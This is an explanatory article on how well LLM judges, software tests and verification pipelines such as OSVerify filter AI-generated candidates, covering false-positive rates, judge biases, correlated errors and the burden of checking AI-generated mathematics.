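GitHub arrived at much the same rule as Nie and colleagues. Its team first set a limit on how far recall (here, the TPR) could fall, then chose the version that removed the most false alarms within that limit. On a stored set of test cases, the filter cut false alarms by 95%. GitHub doesn't disclose the limit, so outsiders cannot work out how heavily it weighed a missed credential.

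The team also found that it could not count every dismissed alert as a false alarm. Developers sometimes dismissed an alert because they had already replaced the credential, or because they accepted the risk and wanted to get on with their work. Anyone who estimates a filter's precision from how reviewers handled its candidates can run into the same problem.

### When other people do the checking

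So far, we have assumed that whoever sets the threshold also bears the burden of reviewing and any harm. If a company instead publishes its candidates and leaves others to check them, it gains some of the benefit, at least in publicity, but bears little of the burden or harm, so its own best threshold may be close to zero. When the burden and harm to everyone are counted, the best threshold in the example is still 36%.

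The mathematician Henry Cohn discusses this kind of burden in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), an essay published three weeks before OpenAI's October release. As Nie and colleagues summarise it, Cohn warns that producing AI solutions without verifying them can irresponsibly shift substantial work onto the research community. He describes many of these solutions as "math slop", cryptic and needlessly complicated even when they are correct and contain new ideas. Working through one can be slow and unpleasant, and mathematicians get less credit for it than for the original discovery.

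Cohn's argument also affects the benefit. On this view, a solution is valuable mainly for the understanding it gives people, so an impenetrable one is barely progress. Cohn's example is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. Even if the proof is valid, other mathematicians have not been able to fully understand it, and it has had little of the impact one would hope for. In the cost model, if the expected benefit *aB* falls below the cost of reading, the threshold rises above 100%, and even a candidate that is certain to be correct is not worth passing.

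If a specialist needed two weeks to check each of the 372 groups of results in the October release, checking them all would take one person about 14 years. The real figure could be much lower, since Lean has already checked some of the proofs, or higher, since many groups contain several papers. Celik and Al-Hashimi note that the results were at different stages of verification and that OpenAI later revised or withdrew some.

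The computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton object even to the correct papers. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing it. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) calls the release "industrial pollution" because it competes for a limited supply of human attention. When reviewers are already busy, an hour spent on one paper is taken from another, so each additional paper makes it harder to find time for the others. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) also places the burden on the mathematical community, and proposes that mathematicians refuse to work with AI companies that do not meet enforceable standards of verification and attribution.

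The computer scientist Scott Aaronson takes a more favourable view of the results. The Association for Human Mathematics had condemned the release, complaining that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) compares this to G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had requested all those strange new identities. He has no doubt that if mathematicians came to understand the new ideas in the papers, they could do many new things with them, some of practical value.

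The comparison with Ramanujan fits the benefit but not the volume, because Hardy did not have 372 groups of results to read at once. Aaronson and Cohn agree more than the tone of the dispute suggests. Both expect most of the benefit to come after people have understood the ideas, which is the step that takes the most work. Aaronson mentions that this step could be avoided by letting AI models understand and apply the ideas themselves, but would prefer to keep human understanding at the centre.

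## How often do automatic metrics accept bad outputs and reject good ones?

The filter in the running example passes 80% of good candidates and 20% of bad ones. Most LLM judges that researchers have measured pass more of both, usually more than 90% of the good outputs and about half or more of the bad ones.

### Judges that approve almost everything

The pattern is clearest in *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), in which 14 language models each wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. The same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid, given the assignment, the student's program, a corrected program and the test results. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, nearly 6,000 items.

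Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback (the true positive rate, or TPR), but they typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback (the true negative rate, or TNR).

Accuracy hides this weakness because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge with a TPR of 96% and an FPR of 75% would classify about 91% of that feedback correctly. In the running example, where 95% of candidates are bad, the same judge would be right only 29% of the time. It would pass 48 of the 50 good candidates and about 712 of the 950 bad ones. Discarding the same number of candidates at random would keep 38 good ones, so the judge saves about 10 more, but the reviewer still has to read about 760 of the 1,000 candidates.

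| Filter | TPR | FPR | Good candidates lost, of 50 | Reviews per good candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0 | 20 |
| Typical single judge | 96% | 75% | 2 | 15.8 |
| Veto by any 4 of 14 judges | 95.5% | 69.1% | 2 | 14.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 83.8% | 46.5% | 8 | 11.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strictest judge and also rejected the most good feedback. The veto in the third row is Jain and colleagues' own rule, which rejects an item if at least four of the 14 judges label it invalid. A simple majority vote had a TNR of only 19.2%, because judges that tend to accept items outvote the few that detect a fault. The veto raised the TNR to 30.9%. But more than a quarter of the invalid items were accepted by every judge, so no voting rule could have caught them.

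The veto also handles missing verdicts better. About 9.7% of the judges' verdicts were unusable, mostly because the reply did not match the required format. A rule that requires ten approvals out of 14 counts each missing verdict against the candidate and so rejects good candidates by accident, while a veto counts only objections.

Jain and colleagues then used the judges for a different purpose, estimating what share of a model's outputs is good. If that share is *g*, a judge approves a share

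*P* = *g* × TPR + (1 − *g*) × FPR,

and so *g* = (*P* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). Suppose a judge with a TPR of 96% and an FPR of 75% approves 90% of a new model's outputs. Then the share of good ones is 0.15/0.21, or about 71%. If it approves 91%, the estimate jumps to 76%. With so lenient a judge, a small error in the approval rate becomes an error about five times as large in the estimate.

One way to reduce this problem is to fit all the judges and models together. Fourteen judges rating 14 models give 196 approval rates, from which a regression estimates 42 unknowns: each model's share of good outputs, and each judge's true positive and true negative rates. The fit also uses human labels for a few models. Without these labels, the largest error was 15.8 percentage points. Labels for one model reduced it to 2.8 points, level with the best voting rule, and labels for five reduced it to 1.2.

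The regression assumes that a judge's TPR and TNR are the same for every model it rates. It also estimates how many outputs are good without identifying which ones. A team could use it to estimate the base rate of good outputs among its candidates, but would still need a better filter to pick them out.

### Patches that pass their tests

Software tests are usually stricter than these judges, but they also pass a lot of work that people would reject. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, examines this for pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes to a project's code. Four maintainers, who decide which changes to merge into an open-source project, reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real reports on the code-hosting site GitHub. The patches came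 from five models, the newest of them Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

The models produced 475 patches, and 265 passed the benchmark's tests. METR's averages imply that the maintainers would have merged about 100 of those. But maintainers disagree with one another. The same four maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They did not know which patches were human-written, and they accepted only 68% of these. After adjusting for this disagreement, METR estimates that about half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not be merged.

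If "good" means "a maintainer would merge it", these figures give the tests an FPR of about 44%, or 35% after the adjustment. Both estimates assume that the tests reject no good patches, which seems nearly true. The maintainers looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found wrongly rejected patches for only one issue.

The maintainers rejected passing patches for three main reasons: the patch didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or it was badly written or ignored the project's standards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also complained more often that its patches didn't work. The progress from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was mostly in code quality. Many of the rejected patches were probably worth repairing. METR points out that the models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually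 revise their work after a review.

Acceptance is much higher in everyday use. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that real projects accepted 83.8% of pull requests written with AI agents, compared with 91.0% of those written by people. Most rejections were for project-related reasons, such as someone else having already made the change. These pull requests are a different population, though, because a developer had usually decided that each was worth submitting, and about 45% of the accepted ones were revised at least once.

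The FPR also falls if "good" only means "works correctly". SWE-ABS is a stronger set of tests for the same benchmark, designed to catch faults that the original tests miss. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that 2,682 of 14,446 patches by 39 AI agents, or 18.6%, passed the original tests but failed the stronger ones. That is far below METR's figure of one half.

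Even that figure may be too high, because stronger tests can reject correct patches. When Shen and colleagues rechecked 60 patches that the stronger tests had rejected, they reclassified eight as correct. In seven of the eight, the test required a detail of the official repair that the issue never mentioned. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, such tests are common because developers write them to check one particular change, not to define what any valid solution must do.

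Tests written by language models can have much higher error rates in either direction. *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (2025) describes an earlier filter that discarded a patch only if it failed all five generated tests. Between 65% and 92% of the patches it kept were good, but it kept only 30% to 41% of the good ones. For more than half of the issues, none of the five tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the official repair, so even a correct patch could fail them all. The paper's own tests raised the share of good patches kept to between 48% and 73%, so at least a quarter were still lost.

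Some tests have the opposite fault and would pass a useless patch. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined coding agents' changes intended to make programs faster. For most of the merged changes, the accompanying tests also passed on the original, slow code. Such tests may catch a patch that breaks the program, but they cannot distinguish a patch that speeds it up from one that does nothing.

### Current models as code reviewers

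A team can add an LLM judge after the tests to catch errors the tests miss. Shen and colleagues tried this in November 2026 with three current Claude models. Each model reviewed the same 90 patches for Django, a web framework, all of which had passed the original tests. By the corrected labels, 55 were wrong and 35 were correct. The judges could read the code, run it and write their own tests, but had no internet access and could not see the official fix.

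Claude has an effort setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. Higher effort lowered the FPR of all three models:

| Judge | FPR, low effort | FPR, medium | FPR, high | TPR, high | Cost per review, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 94% | $0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 91% | $0.05 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 89% | $0.01 |

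Opus therefore rejected very few correct patches, but even at high effort it accepted nearly half of the wrong ones. If five out of six incoming patches (83%) are correct, as is roughly true for Django, 91% of the patches it approves will be correct. At the running example's base rate, the same TPR and FPR would leave the reviewer with about 10 candidates to read for each good one. Opus might do better in practice, because the wrong patches here had already passed one filter, and an ordinary pool would include more failures that are easy to detect.

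At low effort, Opus returned 18 of its 90 verdicts without any reasoning. All 18 were approvals, and six of the approved patches were wrong.

The judge's memory of Django's public code may also have led it to accept wrong patches. For many issues, Opus could reproduce much of the official repair from the description alone. It accepted 71% of wrong patches in reviews that relied on such a memory, compared with 46% in the others. A wrong patch may look safer than it is when it resembles the remembered repair, but the patches in the reviews that relied on memory may instead have been harder to judge.

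The labels are again the main source of uncertainty. Of the 55 patches labelled wrong, 32 lacked behaviour that the issue may not require, so some of Opus's apparent mistakes may have been correct approvals. Shen and colleagues calculate that if a fifth of the patches labelled wrong were correct, the FPR of Opus at high effort would be 33%.

### Checking an answer against its source

Judges do much better when the error is a specific claim and they can see the correct version. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) edited source passages to support a false claim, such as a 35% rise in attendance where the original reported 48%. Models then answered questions from the edited passages, and GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash checked the answers against the originals. The judges missed the false claim 15.4% of the time when an answer adopted it outright, and a third of the time when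 an answer gave both the false and the true version.

The TPR is harder to establish. The judges flagged many answers that had avoided the planted claim, but when Selvam and Ghosh reviewed 25 of these flags, they found no false alarms. Some of the answers, for example, contained a different error, which the labels missed because they recorded only whether an answer had adopted the planted claim. Calculating the TPR from those labels would therefore have made the judges look worse than they were.

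The study also found little evidence that judges miss more errors in answers written by their own model. On the same answers, the judge using the model that wrote them caught planted errors only 0.5 percentage points less often than the other two judges, well within the margin of error.

### Why missing information gets through

A source helps much less when the error is an omission. In three published audits of AI scribes, which listen to medical consultations and write the clinical notes, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM judges notice them.

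Fox and colleagues first had to create notes with known errors. They could not use clinicians' existing notes as an answer key, because all 98 that they audited differed from the recorded consultation in at least one material way. They corrected these notes and made 500 flawed copies, each with one fact removed, added or altered. They then ran eight versions of a judge, each of which was given the transcript and a single note.

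One measure was how often the judge scored a flawed note below its correct version, where guessing would give 50%. The judge's eight versions did so 79% to 94% of the time when facts were added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when facts were missing.

In practice, a filter gets a single note with no correct version to compare it with. The best of the eight flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of correct ones. Used as a filter, it would pass 93.5% of correct notes (TPR) and 91.7% of notes with an omission (FPR), which in the running example would cut the reviews per good candidate only from 20 to 19.6. When the same judge was used to detect wrong statements in a separate set of medical texts, its FPR was about 49% at a TPR of 90%.

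A single FPR for "bad notes" is therefore an average that depends on the mix of errors. If 70% of flawed notes had an omission and the rest had a wrong statement, this judge's FPR would be about 79%. If the scribe began producing more omissions and fewer wrong statements, the FPR would rise even though the filter hadn't changed.

An added or altered fact is probably easier to catch because it leaves text in the note that the judge can compare with the transcript. The judge has to identify a missing fact without such a cue. Fox and colleagues also cite a study in which physicians caught both kinds of error at about the same rate, so the difference may be specific to machine judges.

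They tried five remedies, none of which gave a usable filter:

- **Asking about completeness.** Judges told to look for missing information flagged up to 42% of notes with omissions, but also up to 32% of correct notes.
- **Scores instead of verdicts.** A score from 0 to 10 produced fewer flags of both kinds and separated the notes little better.
- **Repeated questions.** Asking eight times and combining the answers had the smallest and least reliable effect.
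- **New wording.** One judge already in commercial use had been told that "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting the line lowered its detection rate from 16.4% to 13.1%. An explicit instruction to report omissions raised it to 25.6%, but the judge still flagged 12.1% of correct notes, above the 10% that Fox and colleagues consider tolerable.
- **Automatic prompt rewriting.** A program that revised the prompt after each round of mistakes found versions that seemed better, but the gains disappeared on new consultations.

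Most of these remedies changed how many notes the judge flagged, which is equivalent to moving the threshold, but barely improved its ability to distinguish the two kinds of note.

The judge did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. A single prompt of this kind, with reasoning allowed, caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and flagged 6.2% of the correct ones, so its FPR was still 63%. Fox and colleagues had run the failed remedies without reasoning, to match the budgets of real applications. A Gemini-based judge that didn't use the list also did somewhat better, catching about 20%. The exact figures probably depend on the model and settings, but the gap between detecting wrong facts and detecting missing ones appeared in both model families.

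### How a bias becomes a systematic mistake

Some mistakes come from features unrelated to quality, such as length, tone or the order of the answers. If a judge gives longer answers a few extra points, a long, bad answer that would otherwise score just below the threshold will pass, which is a false positive. If the judge takes points off for length, a long, good answer that would otherwise score just above the threshold will fail, which is a false negative.

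These mistakes affect the same kind of answer every time, so generating more answers in the same style will not replace a good one that the metric rejected.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measured such effects in two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each judge compared pairs of answers, one known to be better, before and after a change that should not affect the verdict. The table shows how many more verdicts per hundred changed than when the same prompt was sent twice. The last column gives the mistake to expect if a filter scored each answer alone and reacted to the change in the same way.

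| Change | 2024 judges | 2026 judges | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the order of the answers | 21–37 | 1–6 | none, as there is no order |
| Padding the worse answer | 2–16 | 0–3 | false positive |
| Padding the better answer | 4–7 | 10–19 | false negative |
| Adding an invented citation to the better answer | 7–14 | 26–35 | false negative |
| Rewriting either answer in an emotional tone | 17–30 | 29–38 | false negative, if the judge dislikes the tone |
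| Claiming that most people prefer the worse answer | 3–15 | 1–6 | false positive |

If the filter ranks candidates and keeps only the top-ranked one, a single changed verdict can make it reject a good answer and accept a bad one in its place.

Newer judges are largely free of the best-known bias, which is favoring an answer because of its position. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored padded answers higher, but the 2026 judges score them lower, so length bias now tends to discard good answers, whereas it once let bad ones through. Tone and citations affect the newer judges' scores at least as much as they affected the older judges' scores. Some of this effect may be justified, since the citations were fake and sometimes implausible, and an emotional rewrite can make an answer less clear.

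Other measurements also show that stronger judges are less biased on the classic tests, though the difference is smaller. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that swapping the answers changed 32% of the verdicts of a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and 12% to 15% of those of the much stronger MiniMax models. Padding affected 55% of the small model's verdicts and about 13% of the MiniMax models' verdicts. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Lukassen and colleagues, who used different questions and subtracted the verdicts that change by chance.

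Reward models, which score one output at a time, have similar problems. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested seven reward models and 11 LLM judges, all older than the 2026 judges in the table. They gave the worse answer an irrelevant advantage and counted how many correct verdicts became wrong. Attractive formatting reversed 20% to 50% of the reward models' correct verdicts, and extra length reversed 13% to 38%.

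Zhou and colleagues also added a statement of the writer's race to the better answer, which overturned up to 55% of correct verdicts. A filter that reacted this way would discard good answers for mentioning an identity. But the study had no neutral statement for comparison. Lukassen and colleagues included one, "software engineer", and it changed about as many verdicts as the identities did, so simply adding a statement may explain part of the effect Zhou and colleagues found.

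Ordinary accuracy tests can miss these errors. Two of the reward models were each right about 83% of the time on unaltered answers, yet irrelevant changes overturned 11% of one model's correct verdicts and 23% of the other's. A test that alters only the worse answer can also mislead. Lukassen and colleagues also examined typed decision models, which are judges that return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text and cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 LLM judges. Adding a fake citation to the worse answer raised a typical model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, but adding it to the better answer lowered accuracy to 41%.

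## Does asking several judges, or checking one alleged error at a time, make the filter better?

An obvious remedy for a judge that passes half of the bad candidates is to ask more than one judge. This would work very well if the judges made their mistakes independently. Suppose a candidate must satisfy two judges with independent mistakes, each with the running example's TPR of 80% and FPR of 20%. Both accept only 4% of the bad candidates (20% of 20%), so the reviewer reads about 2.2 candidates for each good one instead of 5.75. However, both accept only 64% of the good candidates (80% of 80%).

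In practice, judges tend to make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for the effect. If two judges have false positive rates *f*₁ and *f*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their mistakes, the share of bad candidates that both accept is

*f*₁*f*₂ + *ρ*√(*f*₁(1 − *f*₁)*f*₂(1 − *f*₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared mistakes. The same formula with true positive rates gives the share of good candidates that both accept. The next table applies the formula to the running example.

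| Correlation | TPR of the pair | FPR of the pair | Reviews per good candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 4% | 2.19 |
| 0.3 | 68.8% | 8.8% | 3.43 |
| 0.7 | 75.2% | 15.2% | 4.84 |
| 0.95 | 79.2% | 19.2% | 5.61 |
| One judge alone | 80% | 20% | 5.75 |

At a correlation of 0.95, the second judge is almost useless.

### How similar the mistakes are

Correlations that high do occur when a team asks the same model repeatedly. In their July 2026 audit, Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better of two answers several times, with some randomness in each reply. Mistakes in repeated verdicts had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. A formula that treated the mistakes as independent typically missed a majority vote's actual accuracy by eight or nine percentage points, while one that included the correlation missed by less than one.

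Different models disagree more, but not as much as one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth is roughly

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is now the average correlation between pairs of judges. It was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. However many judges one added at that correlation, the panel would never be worth more than 2.6. By the same formula, five verdicts from a Qwen3 judge are worth about 1.04.

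The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time. A majority of equally accurate but independent judges would have been right about 94% of the time. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on two other sets of questions the best judge outperformed the panel, though a team needs human labels to identify the best judge. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

A judge's answer counted as wrong if it differed from the most common answer among 100 people, and some of the questions are ambiguous. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy barely helped, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their mistakes slightly more alike.

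*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives shared training text, similar architectures and reused prompts as reasons to expect correlated errors among judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, so using better judges may reduce the number of mistakes without making those mistakes more independent.

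Teams are often advised to choose judges from different developers. In Kohli's panel, however, each of the three pairs with the most similar mistakes combined models from different developers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most similar pair. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, using simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a team would do better to look for two judges with low false positive rates than for two from different developers.

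Some mistakes that judges share can be detected without human labels. Gorbett and colleagues asked about pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two judges each accept both claims, they must both have accepted the same false one. But the check cannot catch a judge that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because its answers are consistent. The check would also be hard to apply to a long proof or a medical note, which has no obvious opposite.

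### When a majority vote lowers precision

Shared mistakes can also make a majority vote worse than a single verdict. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) analysed the verdicts of eight LLM judges on 11,015 wrong answers to the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500. A third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the judges. A majority vote always passes these answers, whereas a single judge picked at random would sometimes reject one.

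Whether this lowers precision depends on what the vote does to good answers. The formula for precision can be rewritten as

precision = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × FPR/TPR),

where *p* is the base rate. Voting changes only the ratio of FPR to TPR. A majority vote therefore lowers precision exactly when it multiplies the FPR by a larger factor than the TPR. The base rate affects how far precision moves, but not the direction.

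For example, suppose the base rate is 5% and each call to a judge has a 90% chance of accepting a good answer. Three in ten bad answers are persuasive, and each call has a 70% chance of accepting a persuasive one. The judges never accept the other bad answers, so a single call has an FPR of 21%. The last column shows the results if every bad answer had the same 21% chance of acceptance instead.

| Calls | TPR | FPR | Precision | Precision if all bad answers were alike |
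|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 21% | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 23.5% | 17.9% | 31.0% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 27.0% | 16.3% | 68.6% |
| No limit | 100% | 30% | 14.9% | 100% |

With enough calls, a majority vote accepts every answer that a single call would accept more than half the time and rejects every answer that a single call would accept less than half the time. This helps good answers little, because most were already passing, but it raises the acceptance rate of persuasive bad answers from 70% to 100%.

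A rising FPR does not always lower precision, as Iyengar also shows with an example. If the judges here accepted good answers only 60% of the time, unlimited voting would still raise the FPR from 21% to 30%, but precision would rise from 13.1% to 14.9%.

The real judges gave mixed results. On MATH-500, a majority vote of nine calls, each to a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. The acceptance of wrong answers rose by a larger factor (1.05 against 1.03), so precision over the whole set fell slightly. Precision fell on 61% of individual problems, but the average per problem hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the vote cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised that of correct ones by 7%. Average precision per question rose from 56.9% to 63.8%. A team can find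 out whether voting improves precision on its own task by running several judges on a small set of labelled candidates.

Lower precision may also be acceptable. Going from one call to three in the worked example would pass about four more good candidates and 24 more bad ones per thousand. With the costs used earlier, that is worthwhile if the reviewer catches every bad candidate, but not if the reviewer misses 10% of them.

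The majority rule is part of the problem. If the filter in the example required eight approvals out of nine, precision would rise to 41%, but the filter would lose 22.5% of the good answers. The minority veto of Jain and colleagues likewise lets a few rejections outweigh a majority of approvals. With unlimited calls, a cut-off at 80% approval would separate good answers from bad ones perfectly, because even the persuasive bad answers get only 70% approval.

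Real candidates are harder to separate. Nie and colleagues found that, even with the best possible cut-off, a voting filter did no better with 64 verdicts than with 16 on two sets of proofs. Extra votes give a better estimate of how convincing the judge finds a candidate, but they do little to help when a good proof looks suspicious or a bad one looks sound.

### Checking one alleged error at a time

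OSVerify, which Nie and colleagues published in October 2026, asks the judge a different question. Instead of asking whether a solution is correct, it collects possible errors and then checks each one separately:

1. A language model splits the solution into two consecutive parts, and splits each of those again if that seems useful. With the usual limit of two rounds, this gives up to seven nested pieces: the whole solution, two halves and four quarters.
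2. For each piece, the model lists possible errors. It always sees the problem and the full solution, so that it does not mistake something proved elsewhere for a gap. Each allegation must point to a specific claim or step and explain why it could sink the solution.
3. A validator, which is a second use of the same model, receives the problem, the solution and one alleged error. It decides whether the error is not real, real but minor, or substantial enough to invalidate the solution. The system repeats this 16 times for each allegation.
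4. The solution's score is the highest share of "substantial" verdicts that any one allegation received. The filter rejects the solution if that score reaches a threshold, and passes it if nobody alleged an error.

The method assumes that checking an alleged error is easier than finding one. To find an error, a judge must examine every step and decide which ones look suspicious. A judge that already has a specific step to check can put all its effort into it.

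One of the test solutions illustrates this. The problem concerns a rectangle cut into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. Expert annotators originally accepted the solution, which claimed that every cut must then run all the way across. But someone who singles out that claim can refute it by drawing three rectangles: a wide one along the top and two squares side by side below. The cut between the squares stops halfway up, and no three rectangles share a corner.

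Nie and colleagues also found that the model gpt-oss-120b had an AUROC of 0.68 when it judged whole solutions to research problems and 0.90 when it judged individual alleged errors. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The two tasks involve different items, and another AI model, GPT-6 Astra, labeled the alleged errors, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

The validation step is essential, because models allege many errors that do not exist. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, a 2025 benchmark, tested whether models could find 91 known errors in 83 published papers. The best model found 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of the errors it alleged were on the list. Newer models are much better at this, but *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that models given prompts designed to catch errors rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs.

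The validator also has to be more accurate than the filter as a whole, because a good solution fails if the validator wrongly confirms even one allegation. If it wrongly confirmed 5% of false allegations, with each error independent of the others, a good solution with three allegations against it would have a 14% chance of rejection.

### What OSVerify gained

Nie and colleagues tested the method on three sets of mathematical solutions. Putnam100 comes from a university competition, Hard2Verify contains solutions by AI models to competition problems, and FirstProof-Eval covers 20 research problems. The filter could not see the reference solutions or use a proof checker. Nie and colleagues chose two fairly weak models as judges, to imitate cases where the problems are too hard for the judge to solve reliably.

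The main baseline was the 16-verdict vote described earlier, with the same model as judge. The table shows the share of bad solutions that each method rejected with its threshold set to reject at most 5% of the good ones.

| Benchmark (good / bad solutions) | Model | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (50 / 58) | gpt-oss-120b | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
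| | gpt-5-mini | 58.1% | 82.9% | – |
| Hard2Verify (37 / 163) | gpt-oss-120b | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| | gpt-5-mini | 82.9% | 85.7% | – |
| FirstProof-Eval (35 / 59) | gpt-oss-120b | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |
| | gpt-5-mini | 42.6% | 60.0% | – |

A single verdict did worse than voting. On Putnam100 and FirstProof-Eval, one call to either model lost more than 5% of the good solutions, so it could not meet the limit.

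At a base rate of 5%, the FirstProof-Eval results for gpt-oss-120b imply that the number of reviews per good candidate would fall from about 13.8 to 9.4. The reviewer would still spend most of the time on bad proofs.

The Putnam100 figures are the largest and probably the least trustworthy. All the good solutions are official ones and language models wrote all the bad ones, so a filter could do well partly by recognising the style of an official solution. Hard2Verify avoids this problem because models wrote everything in it. OSVerify helped gpt-oss-120b a good deal there but helped gpt-5-mini by less than three percentage points, perhaps because voting with gpt-5-mini already worked well.

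The sets are also small. With 35 good solutions, a 5% limit allows the filter to lose only one, so a single solution can determine the threshold. Losing one of 35 is compatible with a long-run loss rate of up to about 13%. Nie and colleagues also chose each threshold on the same solutions they used for scoring, which inflates the results of both methods. However, OSVerify also beat voting in a small check with thresholds set on separate Putnam solutions.

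### The trained validator and the cost

The last column of the table comes from a version of gpt-oss-120b that Nie and colleagues trained to validate errors. They used reinforcement learning on 1,687 alleged errors from competition solutions, rewarding the model for each correct verdict. Any error alleged against a good solution counted as not substantial. An error alleged against a bad solution counted as substantial if the untrained validator, which saw the reference answer, judged it substantial in at least three of five votes.

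Training helped most on Putnam100, where it raised the share of bad solutions the filter could reject without losing any good ones from 0% to 85.8%. But much of the training data came from Putnam solutions, so the model may have learned what official solutions look like. On the research problems, which were absent from training, the gain was about four percentage points at the 5% limit, and on Hard2Verify there was no gain.

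OSVerify needs a lot of computing. On Hard2Verify, it used about 187,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per solution, about half of them for validation and the rest for splitting the solution and proposing errors. Nie and colleagues therefore also compared the methods using the same amount of computing. With about 128,000 tokens per Putnam100 solution and the best settings for each method, voting rejected 41.4% of the bad solutions, OSVerify 86.2% and the trained version 94.8%. Extra computing alone does not explain the gain, since voting had stopped improving well before that point. On FirstProof-Eval, the trained validator matched the untrained system's 58% with a little over a quarter of the computing.

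Nie and colleagues also took alleged errors from a debate between several copies of a model and from PFBV, a system that rewrites a proof as self-contained blocks and checks each one. Adding OSVerify's validation to PFBV raised the share of bad Hard2Verify solutions it rejected from 89.6% to 94.4% at the 5% limit. OSVerify alone rejected a smaller share than this combination, which suggests that the separate validation step is useful even when a different method finds the errors.

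### Research papers and software

To check real research, Nie and colleagues replaced the weak judges with frontier models. This version found mistakes that OpenAI's own models had overlooked in all 11 OpenAI preprints, though the preprints' main results stood after correction. OSVerify also found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem open for more than 50 years. The human authors had missed it, as had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro in 12 rounds of review.

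These cases show that the method can find errors that other careful checks miss. They do not give a TPR or an FPR, because Nie and colleagues do not report how many false allegations the system confirmed or how it treated papers without mistakes. There is some evidence that the system can also pass good work. It accepted proofs of three open conjectures in the Langlands program, a network of ideas linking number theory and geometry, and experts later confirmed the proofs.

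Other mistakes were more serious. Within a day of releasing its 722 October manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Nie and colleagues do not say whether their 11 preprints came from the same release.

Checking every step can still make a filter too strict. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a small test of such a system, which caught all 10 invalid proofs but passed only eight of the 11 valid ones, a TPR of 73%. With only 10 invalid proofs, the result is also compatible with an FPR of up to about 26%.

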